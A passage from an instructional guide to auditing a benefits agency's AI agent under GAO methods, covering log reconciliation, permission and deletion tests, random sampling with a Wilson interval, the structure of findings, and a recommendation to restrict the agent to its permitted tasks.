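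GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) recommends tracing from source documents to a database to find missing entries, and from the database back to the documents to find entries that do not belong. If the auditor had only traced the agent log's entries back to the data store, every one would have matched, and the auditor would not have found the entries missing from the log.

The gap is also larger than the 12,000 reads, because neither log records when a later run loads a cached summary. The agency keeps the full text of each run for 60 days, so the auditor can search the month's text but not the text from earlier months. The auditor finds that at least one cached summary entered the agent's context in 2,600 of the month's 10,000 runs.

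GAO gives auditors three possible verdicts on data: sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. Each verdict applies to a particular use of the data, not to the database as a whole. The auditor reaches a different one for each of three uses:

- **What caseworkers asked for:** the agent log is sufficiently reliable, because its instructions match the saved text.
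- **How many people's records the agent received:** the agent log is not sufficiently reliable, because it omits the cache.
- **How much the agent used the cache in earlier months:** the reliability of the agency's estimate is undetermined, because it comes from a manager's memory and nobody can test it.

### Step 3: Test the permissions

The agency's administrator gives the auditor a list of 18 fields that the agent can read, which exactly matches the purpose statement. The auditor then uses the agent's credential to request every field in a fictional claimant's records and is able to read 19, one more than the list shows.

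The extra field is the claimant's bank account number. The agency needs it to pay benefits, but none of the three permitted tasks uses it. A technician had opened the field for a payment project that the agency later abandoned, and nobody had updated the list.

The summary program fetches whole records instead of selected fields, so it has put account numbers for 4,000 households into a model's context. None of the 400,000 reads in the agent log requested an account number, so an auditor who checked only that log could conclude that the agent's access was properly limited, or at least that the extra permission had done no harm. The auditor searches the stored summaries and finds no account numbers in them, so the exposure seems to have been limited to the model's context.

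The technician's mistake made the field available. The auditor concludes that it stayed available because nobody compares the agent's actual permissions with the purpose statement after a change. GAO asks auditors to consider such control weaknesses when they look for the cause of a finding. Removing the field would correct this error, but a regular comparison would also catch later ones.

### Step 4: Review a random sample

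The auditor picks 600 of the 10,000 runs at random. Two reviewers separately read each run's instruction, searches, results and final output. At 15 minutes a run, this takes each of them 150 hours. They disagree about three runs and settle those by discussing the wording of the purpose statement.

They conclude that nine runs fall outside the purpose:

- Four located people for the revenue department.
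- Three looked up the wages of claimants' adult children who lived elsewhere.
- Two listed every claimant in a landlord's buildings after the landlord complained about unpaid rent.

The word search in Step 1 missed one of the four revenue runs because that run's instruction was "confirm where these clients live now". The run gave the department three more addresses, which brings the known total to 62 runs and 343 people.

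Nine out of 600 is 1.5%. The auditor calculates a 95% interval around that figure with a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is 0.015, *n* is 600, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.8% to 2.8%, or roughly 80 to 280 runs that month, with a best estimate of 150. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)*, gives 0.5% to 2.5%. It is less accurate when violations are rare, and here it would make the agent look slightly better.

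Without the random sample, the auditor would probably have reported the 61 revenue runs as the whole problem. The best estimate of the total is more than twice as high, and more than half the violations in the sample did not involve the revenue department.

The auditor also examines 40 runs that look risky, for example because the caseworker shares a surname or former address with someone the agent looked up. Five of these fall outside the purpose. In one, a caseworker asked for the new address of a woman who had no open case, shared the caseworker's surname and had previously lived at the caseworker's address. The random sample had a 6% chance of including that run.

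The 40 runs were chosen because they looked risky, so the auditor can't apply their 12.5% rate of improper runs (five of 40) to the whole month. Doing so would give 1,250 improper runs, which is far too many. GAO considers statistical sampling stronger when auditors need a representative picture and accepts targeted selection when they don't. The auditor therefore reports the two sets of results separately.

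### Step 5: Test deletion

After the audited month, the auditor adds 30 fictional claimants to the records and gives the agent ordinary tasks that involve them. The auditor then confirms where their data went. All 30 appear in the agent's saved notes and its search index, and 12 also appear in the summary program's output.

The agency deletes the 30 claimants' records under its normal procedure, which allows 30 days. Its deletion report lists 30 successes but covers only the databases, the saved notes and the index. An auditor who accepted the report would certify that the procedure works without checking the summary cache, which still holds all 12 summaries. In a new run, the agent loads one of them and repeats the fictional claimant's old address.

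The cause is in the program's code, which rewrites a summary when one of the household's records changes but has no step for removing a summary when the records disappear. The auditor compares the whole cache with the agency's list of past deletions and finds summaries of 140 real households whose records the agency had already deleted. Because this comparison covers every summary, 140 is a count and needs no confidence interval.

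### Step 6: Write the findings

A finding in a government audit can have up to four parts. The criteria are the rule or standard, and the condition is what the auditor found. The cause explains the difference between them, and the effect is its consequence. For the revenue department runs, the auditor writes:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The purpose statement allows three tasks and names the overpayment unit as the only recipient. |
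| Condition | In at least 62 of 10,000 runs, the agent located people for the revenue department. |
| Cause | The software gives every run the same purpose label and does not check the instruction against it. |
| Effect | The revenue department received addresses for at least 343 people. |

The words "at least" are necessary because the word search missed one run and may have missed others. GAO suggests less precise wording like this when data have known limits. Writing that the agent "routinely" located people would be misleading, since 62 runs are 0.6% of the total. GAO requires auditors, where appropriate, to relate the number of cases they find to the number they examined, and advises against adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism the evidence does not support.

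GAO lets auditors report a violation that "has occurred or is likely to have occurred". The auditor separates the two, and adds a third category for questions that the evidence cannot answer:

| Status | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | At least 62 runs located people for the revenue department | Instructions, outputs and emails |
| Shown | The agent log omitted 12,000 reads by the summary program | A match of every entry in the two logs |
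| Shown | The agent's credential could open bank account numbers | The auditor's own test |
| Shown | The cache held summaries of 140 households whose records the agency had deleted | A comparison with the deletion list |
| Likely | About 1.5% of the month's runs fell outside the purpose, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.8% | The random sample |
| Likely | A caseworker used the agent for personal reasons | A shared surname and former address, with no open case |
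| Unknown | How often the agent used cached summaries in earlier months | Neither log recorded it, and the agency had deleted the text |
| Unknown | Whether the revenue department passed the addresses to anyone else | The audit did not cover the department's records |

The last two rows are the easiest to get wrong. The auditor reports that the audit did not examine whether the revenue department shared the addresses. "We found no evidence that the revenue department shared the addresses" would also be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the auditor had looked. GAO requires auditors to put important limits on the evidence beside the finding as well as in the description of methods, where fewer people will see them.

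The sample's 1.5% also applies only to the month the auditor sampled. The revenue official's emails began partway through the year, so earlier months may have had fewer violations. The auditor therefore does not multiply 150 runs by 12 to get an annual figure.

The auditor refers the caseworker's run to investigators, because the logs are enough to confirm the search but not the motive. A detailed public account could warn the caseworker or identify the woman, so the auditor asks the investigators what the report may safely include. In the meantime, the auditor has the agency suspend the caseworker's access.

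Before publication, an experienced colleague who did not work on the audit checks each number and conclusion against the evidence, which GAO calls referencing. Small offices may have nobody to do this. According to Deschutes County's *Audit Committee Meeting* (2024), the Oregon county's internal audit office had not done a similar independent review because both auditors worked on every audit. Two small counties could solve this by checking each other's reports.

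The report must also summarise the agency's response. Here, the agency accepts most of the findings but objects to the one about the 12,000 reads, which it calls system maintenance. The auditor includes the objection and explains that the finding stands because a language model received the records and the agent later used the model's output.

### Continue, restrict or suspend

The agency's director now has to decide what to do with the agent. The director could let it continue unchanged if the violations were minor and the agency had already fixed their causes. Restricting it makes sense if the agency can block the harmful activity and verify that the rest is sound. If the agency cannot do both, or if serious harm would continue in the meantime, it should suspend the agent.

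Managers favor continuing, pointing out that 98.5% of the sampled runs were within the purpose and that the agent finds overpayments caseworkers would miss. But the remaining 1.5% means about 150 improper runs a month. An email telling staff to refuse the revenue department's lists would not stop the searches for adult children's wages or landlords' tenants, or turn off the cache.

A privacy group wants the agent suspended because nobody can establish how it used the cache in earlier months. The objection is serious, but suspension would not recover the missing history. Caseworkers would also go back to searching by hand, and could still look up a former partner. An unexplained source of access would be the strongest reason to suspend the agent, but the auditor has traced all 12,000 missing reads to a program that the agency can switch off.

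The auditor therefore recommends restricting the agent to the three permitted tasks. GAO advises addressing recommendations to people with the authority to act and making them specific, feasible, cost-effective and measurable. The auditor asks the director to make four changes within ten working days:

1. Have the software check each instruction against the permitted tasks, hold any that do not clearly match for a supervisor, and send results only to the overpayment unit.
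2. Remove the agent's access to bank account numbers, and compare its permissions with the purpose statement after every change.
3. Switch off the summary program and delete the cache, after giving the auditor an encrypted copy as evidence with its own deletion date.
4. Ask the revenue department to delete the 343 people's addresses unless it can show a separate legal right to them.

Some runs will be slower without the cache. To restore it, the agency must first log every summary the agent loads and add the cache to its deletion procedure.

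After a month, the auditor will test the changes by reconciling the logs again, repeating the permission and deletion tests, and drawing a new random sample of 600 runs. If all 600 are within the purpose, the violation rate is probably below about 0.5%. One or two violations would not prove that the changes had failed, but the auditor would want to know whether they had the same causes as before.

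Under the recommendation, the director should suspend the agent if the agency misses the ten-day deadline, if the new reconciliation finds reads that nobody can explain, or if the agent again gives someone's address to an outside body. The auditor has already checked the 343 people against the state's list of protected addresses and found no matches. A single match would have justified suspending the agent at once, and the agency would have had to warn that person before doing anything else.
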